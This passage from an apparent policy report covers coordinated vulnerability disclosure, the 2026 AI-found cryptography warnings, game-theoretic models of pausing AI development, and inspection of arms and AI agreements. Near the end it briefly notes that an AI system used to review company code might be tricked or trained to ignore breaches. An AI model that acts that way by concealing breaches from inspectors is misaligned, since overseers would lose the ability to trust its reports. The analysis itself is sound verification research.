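Morris's condition for a joint start is easy to meet here because the vendors share a calendar and lose almost nothing by releasing a fix an hour before the rest. The second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft regularly releases its fixes, also gives them a focal point. The planned dates in both of the following cases fell on that day.

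### The internet's naming system, 2008

The Domain Name System turns a web address into the number that a computer needs to reach the site. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw that could let attackers send people to fake sites. The flaw was in the system's design, so many competing products shared it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose organisation made the most widely used naming software, and on 31 March sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair. They chose 8 July as the release date. The flaw stayed secret for the fourteen weeks until then, when Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and others released their fixes together.

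The fixes did little good until network operators installed them, and most operators had heard nothing before 8 July. Kaminsky tried to give them more time. The fixes made the system harder to deceive in general, so attackers could not easily work back from them to the particular flaw. He also withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he spoke at a conference on 6 August.

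This second embargo lasted 13 days. Some researchers had publicly doubted that the flaw was new, so Kaminsky had explained it in confidence to a few of them, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher Kaminsky had not told, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano then confirmed it by mistakenly publishing a post it had prepared in case the story leaked. The firm soon took the post down, but copies had already spread, and two days later anyone could download working attack software.

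Kaminsky ran a website where people could test whether their internet provider was still vulnerable. In the first days after the release, 86% of the tests found a vulnerable provider. By 24 July this had fallen to 52%. Even a broken embargo thus seems to have given many users time to get protection, though the people who ran the test were not a random sample. Apple did not release its fix until 31 July, ten days after the leak.

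### Meltdown and Spectre, 2018

Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, could let one program read another's data. Google's Project Zero reported the first of them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Several academic teams found the flaws independently and joined the embargo. The usual 90-day embargo would have ended in August, but repairs had to involve chips, operating systems and cloud services at once. AMD later told Congress that Google had extended the deadline twice, to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

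Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers knew about the flaws before they were made public, but many smaller cloud companies did not, and the makers of the FreeBSD operating system heard only in late December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the government because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center was not told in advance either. It first advised the public to replace the affected processors, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

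This embargo could break without anyone betraying the secret, because Linux developers work in public. During the autumn, outsiders saw them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, without a convincing explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained publicly why his company's chips did not need the change, giving outsiders another clue. The technology site *The Register* published a story on 2 January, and other researchers were soon reproducing the flaw. Google released the details on 3 January, six days early, saying that public speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

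### How long a secret lasts

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret and with the time they have to keep it. The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies here, with each week giving every party another chance to err. For N parties and an embargo of T weeks, it becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Here p is the chance that a given party leaks in a given week. The table below uses a p of 0.1%. The figures are illustrative and assume that leaks are independent.

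| Who knows, and for how long | Party-weeks | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 parties for 26 weeks | 520 | 41% |
| 5 parties for 26 weeks, 15 more for the last 6 | 220 | 20% |
| 20 parties for 2 weeks | 40 | 4% |

In this example, telling most parties late halves the risk but leaves them less time to prepare, as FreeBSD found. A short embargo is safer still, and the private mailing list where Linux distributors share such reports limits embargoes to 14 days.

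The model probably understates the danger when parties have to prepare a repair in public view. N does not include Dullien in 2008 or the outsiders who read the Linux code in 2017, because they had not promised to keep anything secret. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since one visible clue can set many people guessing at once, and one newspaper's request for comment can lead several vendors to publish on the same day.

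### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

A vendor takes weeks or months to fix an ordinary flaw. A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography, which keeps data private, can take years to deal with because everyone who relies on the weak method has to replace it.

Some weaknesses need no embargo. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks, found with an AI model, on a proposed signature scheme and a deliberately reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so an embargo would not have protected any users.

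On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish moving to these standards in several years' time, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

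The public had heard part of this three days earlier. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects the US government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes, issued a statement with two other US agencies. The agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US systems to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move the same day.

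Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its timetable but stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

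Anthropic's research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, published on 30 November, caused confusion. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company saw no practical break but had become somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Whitehouse said that the secret discovery was separate from this research. The US standards body, NIST (2026), assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its new standards. Still, organisations are hurrying to adopt methods that researchers are also testing with AI, so they have good reason to build systems whose cryptography they can replace again.

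The move has no single date. Otto, Martin and the companies' joint statement give these.

| Who has to act | What they have to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Use quantum-resistant methods in new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Move its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Complete the move, originally due by 2035 | 2030 |
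| British organisations | Move their highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Different dates do less harm here than with an ordinary fix. A company that switches early gives attackers no new clue about the weakness, because the authorities have told everyone to switch. The danger is switching late. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read when they can, so every month of delay adds to what they may eventually read.

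The secret is unlikely to last until everyone has moved. If 20 parties know it and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it per week, the chance of a leak is about 45% by the end of June 2027 and about 99% by the end of 2030. Others could also discover it independently, which adds to the risk. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

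That makes an early warning sensible, but a warning without details is hard to act on. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that defenders have had to work from little information. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a private briefing, advised people to assume that both main families of present-day public-key cryptography were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda tried to infer the weak algorithms from those the NSA had told operators to remove, much as others had searched Linux code for clues in 2017. Naming the algorithms would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. An agency that breaks codes has a reason to want some weaknesses to last, so his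 case for a different coordinator is strong even if the details stay secret for now.

### The cost of haste

Rushed fixes can cause new problems. In 2008 the first fix for the most widely used domain name software slowed some busy servers, and the developers replaced the fix in early August. On 22 January 2018 Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its Spectre updates because it was making some computers restart unexpectedly.

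AI has increased the number of flaws that need urgent repair. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of failures in November 2026. On 11 November, an outage disrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools. The company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. On 17 November, an internal NSA network for classified information went down during maintenance.

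Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to flaws that AI found. AI had helped uncover serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an alert in October urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some of the NSA's systems did not come back up as expected after this patching. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. The episode shows that urgent patching can take down an important system, but not how often this happens.

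Moving to new cryptography is a much larger change than installing a patch. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the year 2000 repairs, without the years of planning and testing that preceded them. Officials have tried to discourage both delay and panic. NIST called for "urgency and care", and the head of the British agency recommended a measured approach for most users. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

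### When rivals must give up an advantage

Coordinated disclosure is a fairly small burden on vendors, because each wants to fix its own product anyway and usually loses little by holding a finished fix for a few weeks. Anyone can check on the release date whether a vendor has released its fix. If one vendor stalls, whoever found the flaw can still publish it, so stalling does not keep it secret.

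The parties also expect to deal with each other again, which gives them a reason to keep their word. In 2017 the makers of the OpenBSD operating system released a fix for a Wi-Fi flaw weeks before the shared date. Mathy Vanhoef, who found the flaw, had reluctantly agreed to this, but afterwards announced that he would tell OpenBSD about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

Cooperation is harder when the research itself is valuable. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the NSA was considering sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. Soghoian, citing Reuters, wrote that the agency had already halted the companies' work and proposed rules that would give it a first look at later findings. According to Maura Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (8 December 2026), the NSA disputes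 reports that it asked for a pause. A halt could reduce the number of dangerous findings that might leak before the world moves to new standards. The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's objection that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A halt by American companies alone would also deny them knowledge that their foreign rivals could go on acquiring.

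The five AI developers would have the same difficulty with a pause. They could not tell from a fixed date whether the others had stopped, and no one could end a rival's stalling by publishing something, as the finder of a security flaw can. They would also be worse off than security vendors if the agreement broke down. When the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre failed, vendors had been working on their fixes for months and could release many of them within days. A developer that discovered in June that a rival had ignored a pause since March would have to make up three months of lost work before it had a finished system to release in reply.

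## The response window: time to answer a rival who breaks an agreement

The damage from a broken agreement depends on how soon the other parties discover the breach and how fast they can respond. If they respond before the violator gains a lasting advantage, cheating achieves little and the agreement can hold. If they are too slow, the agreement is fragile even when every party prefers it to a race. A party may break it to get a head start or because it fears a rival will do so first.

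### The fear of a surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's. In a later version, Schelling (1980) imagines a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

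His numerical example is an assurance game between two countries. Each gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if the other attacks alone and 0 if both attack. Now suppose each country knows that there is some probability P that the other will attack when it should not, whether by mistake, through irrationality or because it wants war more than anyone realised. Holding back is then worth (1 − P) − 0.5P on average, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). Holding back is better as long as P is below one-half. More generally, if a successful surprise is worth h and suffering one costs h, the condition is

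P < 1 − h

Schelling found that the danger does not build as each side begins to fear the other's fear, provided both know the probabilities. If P is 20%, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so neither country attacks out of fear, and each can work out that the other won't either. If P is 60% for even one of them, both attack. The chance of a deliberate attack therefore either stays where it started or jumps to 100%.

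Fears compound when rival countries rely on imperfect warning systems. A country that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch its own attack. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival starts acting on weaker evidence too. Both end up less safe than if they had agreed to react more slowly.

Making surprise harder helps both sides. If a surprise attack works only half the time, its expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and peace can hold with P as high as 75%. A country can therefore gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its rival, or by paying for the rival's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

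Deep cuts in weapons can make a surprise attack easier. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker needs only a few more than that to leave its victim with fewer than 100. If both have 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Hiding a few dozen extra missiles could therefore be decisive when the limit is 200 but useless when it is 800. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, extended the argument to complete disarmament. In a passage quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, he describes a disarmed world in which ten or more countries keep plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice. In any crisis each would want to strike first, because whoever rebuilt a few weapons before the rest could coerce them.

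### What rivals know about each other

Better information can calm this kind of fear, but it can also intensify a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its level of safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

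For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when the teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If the teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks when its rival is close behind.

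In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team with a lower score can win. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close.

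Their historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and one fits poorly. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built up its own force quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The model implies that this discovery should have slowed the race, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

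Neither model includes an agreement that someone could break. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes closer. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, its firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, where each firm keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Whether an agreement could prevent this depends on how long a party has to respond when a rival cheats.

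### How long a follower needs to catch up

A secret AI project might need months to overtake a rival, whereas a nuclear strike takes minutes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates the number of months, using a model in which a leading country and a follower agree to stop developing more capable AI while continuing their safety research. Gan wants to test proposals such as Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Several of his numbers also come from the AI Futures Project.

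The catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach a leader who has stopped. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion of knowledge the leader has already developed also closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap each month.

1. Once the leader stops, the gap G shrinks by a + dG per month.
2. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d.
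3. The follower catches up when this reaches zero, at a time T for which e^(dT) = 1 + dG₀/a.
4. Let u stand for dG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln(1 + u)/d

Suppose the follower has been keeping pace six months behind the leader, d is 13.2% and u is 3.9, so that diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress at first. Then T is ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months. That is twice the follower's six-month lag because diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower covers 69% of the gap in the first six months and the other 31% in the last six. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would keep its initial speed and need only six months.

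The formula assumes that the follower's own research never speeds up. In Gan's full model it does, because the follower gets more compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and help from better AI systems. He chose the parameters to keep the catch-up time at 12 months, which requires diffusion to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured either figure. They follow from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. Small changes in the lag alter diffusion's share a good deal. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula puts it at 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight.

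The leader can lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, perhaps by guarding research secrets better, would add 2.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its access to chips, would add 1.5 months. An agreement that opened research to inspectors might shorten the catch-up time.

### Why the window shrinks

If the follower secretly advances, the leader keeps its lead only if

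time to discover the advance + time to restart < catch-up time

The leader's response window is the time the rival needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner. The longer the leader takes to restart, the less of that window is left for discovering the breach.

The window gets shorter during the pause even if both countries comply. They stop developing more capable systems but keep building data centres, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. In his model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that begins later has to close the same gap but has more compute. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

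A fixed standard for inspectors can thus become useless without anyone noticing. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret project, and the leader can restart at once. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, the leader responds with two months to spare. If the follower cheats a year later, it overtakes the leader more than a month before the inspectors find out, even though the leader's visible advantage in capability is the same in both cases.

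### What the countries will pay to monitor each other

Inspectors could in principle search harder as the window shrinks, but at some point neither country will think the agreement is worth it. To find that point, Gan sets up a game. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally if both pause or both race. A country that gets away with cheating takes all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing to develop AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way.

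| A country's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that cheats risks discovery. If its rival discovers the breach in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0, the same as from racing. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 by waiting.

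1. Let q be the chance of discovering a breach within the response window. Cheating is then worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q). That is no better than 2.5 if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%.
2. Suppose that monitoring produces m findings per month on average while a country is cheating. Over a window of w months, q is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This number measures the temptation to cheat.
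3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race before this cost, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The catch-up time falls below this critical window at month 18.9. The table shows what happens before then, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left from cooperating |
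|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would end up with 0.70, less than it would get from a race, so both would rather let the agreement lapse.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, and a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The game still predicts that countries will not cheat, because they compare average payoffs. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would require six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. Even the highest level of monitoring the two countries would pay for would catch slightly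 less than half of breaches in time.

### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time, and most of the changes move the date by months.

| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
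| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | Month 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

A delay of one month in restarting costs the agreement about four months, because the catch-up time has to be a month longer and it falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause. Governments could therefore gain a lot by deciding in advance who may order a restart and keeping the necessary staff and equipment ready.

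Shared safety research also helps by raising the payoff from cooperation. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits both countries to the leader's programme, the simulated chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement still lasts longer if this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

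Agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and the agreement could start.

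If the two countries have equal capability, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement can't start. If a decisive lead requires 18 months of such progress, the agreement can last until month 22.8.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, but none of these changes keeps the agreement going for even three. The game covers only a 36-month pause, so it cannot show how much longer cheap monitoring would work. All of the changes also let compute keep growing. A limit on new data centres would address the problem more directly, because the window shrinks only while the compute available to a secret project grows. The model takes compute growth as given, so it does not estimate what such a limit would cost or whether countries would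 accept it.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he chose the other national values, including the cost of monitoring, as illustrations. Modest changes to the payoffs shift the date when the agreement fails. If control were worth 5 instead of 4, the critical window would rise to about 8.1 months and the agreement would fail around month 14. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the date would fall to month 10.8. The assumed speed of AI progress has little effect on it. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and doubling that period from 18 to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

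Monitoring also does not guarantee cooperation. In effect, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so racing is still an equilibrium and the countries again need confidence in each other. With the minimum monitoring, they need complete confidence, because cheating is worth as much as complying if the rival complies, and more if the rival cheats. At the start of the pause, monitoring halfway between the minimum and the most they will pay for lowers the confidence required to about 54%, but uses up about 1.2 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement.

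The game also treats being overtaken as decisive, although the rest of the model does not support this. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A follower's secret advance is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can turn it into a military advantage while it lasts. Roussel and colleagues treat this as an open question in their model of a race between states, where the winner's advantage can vary from nothing to everything, depending partly on how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military one.

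The leader might cheat too. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If the follower's time to respond also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. If the leader would have to complete all 18 months of development to win, the agreement still lasts until month 18.9.

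The game's risks are also much lower than those in the simulation behind it, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, restarting the race would leave the leader worse off. It would recover a half share of control, worth 2, but would have only a 20% chance of surviving. The expected gain is therefore 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 the leader gives up by racing instead of waiting. No amount of monitoring would deter a follower that understood this from cheating.

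Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. The agreement works for little more than four months and offers no protection at the start, when governments would be most anxious about it. If full-speed development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat would be credible from the first day, but the agreement would fail almost immediately because avoiding a race would be worth so little.

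The simulated benefits of a pause depend on another doubtful assumption, that the first country to reach the most advanced level also ends the danger from the other's AI. On that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower instead continues development to the end with its weaker safety programme, the chance is 79%.

Gan solves the game for one review date at a time. A country that expects the agreement to collapse at month 19 may want to cheat at month 17, and its rival can anticipate this. The agreement could then fail earlier than the model predicts. However, Gan points out that the prospect of renewing it repeatedly could make both countries more patient.

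Finally, every finding in the game is true. Real inspectors would sometimes mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project. If a government responds to a finding by restarting, such a mistake could begin the race the agreement was meant to prevent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to report on weaker evidence, the same trade-off Schelling found in warning systems. Each month a government waited for confirmation would shorten the agreement as much as a month's delay in restarting.

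## Verification: finding a breach in time

Gan's model treats the discovery of a breach as a single event. In practice, inspectors have to collect information, someone has to judge whether it shows a breach that matters, and there must still be time to respond. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Collecting the evidence was easy, but the Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites and did not admit the breach until 1989. The delay did little harm, because such a radar takes years to build and the Soviet Union never finished this one. Six years of argument would be far too long for a pause in AI development if a follower needs only 12 months to catch up.

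### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. It bases the frequency of inspections on two measures. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The "conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

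The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
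| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state already has secret plants, engineers who have practised on substitute materials, and the other parts of the bomb ready. The detection goal for metal is longer than the conversion time, so if inspectors come once a month, a state that removes plutonium metal the day after a visit could have weapon parts nearly three weeks before the next one. Inspections can then deter the state only through the threat of later punishment. An agreement can also lengthen the time a state needs, as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did by limiting enriched uranium.

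A visit may also fail to detect a diversion. The IAEA designs its accounting checks to have either a high (90%) or low (20%) chance of detecting one. If monthly checks each had an independent 20% chance, finding a diversion would take five months on average.

The IAEA treats an inconsistency in the records as a possible anomaly, a sign that material may have gone missing, if it involves at least one significant quantity. It treats a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly too. Statistical tests can raise false alarms, and the agency usually keeps the chance of one at 5% or less per test. At 5%, monthly tests at 20 plants would produce about 12 false alarms a year even if every government complied, and inspectors would need time to investigate each one.

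In the early 1990s, inspectors learned that some states had hidden nuclear work at sites they had never declared. The IAEA has since moved towards separate targets for each state, based on the ways it could obtain material for a bomb. But the conversion times in the agency's 2022 glossary are the same as in 2001. An AI inspectorate could not rely on such stable figures, because governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the significant quantity, and in Gan's example the catch-up time falls by more than half in two years.

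### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the information inspectors need can also endanger the state they inspect.

1. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could both gain from an agreement to limit arms.
2. Fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain why they fail to agree, because a state can prove that it complies by letting the other side look wherever it wants.
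3. The inspecting side will accept a deal only if inspections are likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
4. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn about military weaknesses, good targets or disloyal officers.
5. The inspected side will accept a deal only if this knowledge would not tempt the other side to attack or arm.
6. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reassure one side without endangering the other. If no level of openness does both, the deal fails even though both sides would gain from it.

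The third step has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a state can pay k to arm in secret, with a probability λ of succeeding in a given period. Success is worth G more to it than being caught. If it has not yet succeeded, inspectors detect the attempt with probability τ. The inspecting side can offer a reward of at most S for complying, and withdraws it if the state either succeeds, which is visible, or gets caught. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

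[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

If S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.1, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of detecting an attempt when λ is 10%. That rises to 94% when λ is 20% because the technology is easier to master. Inspections therefore need to be much more intrusive for a technology that states can acquire quickly.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting side would learn of a breach at once, so a deal would leave it no worse off than having none. In Gan's model, agreements fail even without this conflict between transparency and security, because he assumes that monitoring is expensive. Coe and Vaynman treat its cost as negligible compared with the cost of arms.

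Their strongest historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not distinguish this obstruction from an attempt to hide weapons, and their suspicion contributed to the invasion of 2003.

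Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. The three sets of arms races that Coe and Vaynman study, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had posed no security risk.

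The conflict is worst when the forbidden activity is small, can start quickly, resembles civilian work and is close to other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation. AI is a difficult case because the same chips can serve customers, train a more capable model or do military work, and an inspector might see trade secrets that would help a rival catch up.

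### Ways to reveal less

Managed access lets the inspected side protect secrets during a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms chosen at random, but inspectors may then miss a breach in the others. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever used this right.

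Neutral inspectors are another option, but a rival can recruit or exploit them. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Even an honest inspector who learns a valuable training method will remember it after the inspection.

A device that shows only whether a party is complying would avoid this problem. From 1996, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on instruments that would measure the radiation from weapons material and show only a green or red light. Governments never put them into regular use. The material's owner has to be sure that the device records nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner has not rigged it.

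*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes an AI system that would read a company's code and experiment records but report only possible breaches, such as a forbidden training method. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all of its code, and that nobody could trick the reviewing system or train it to ignore breaches.

### Checking an AI agreement

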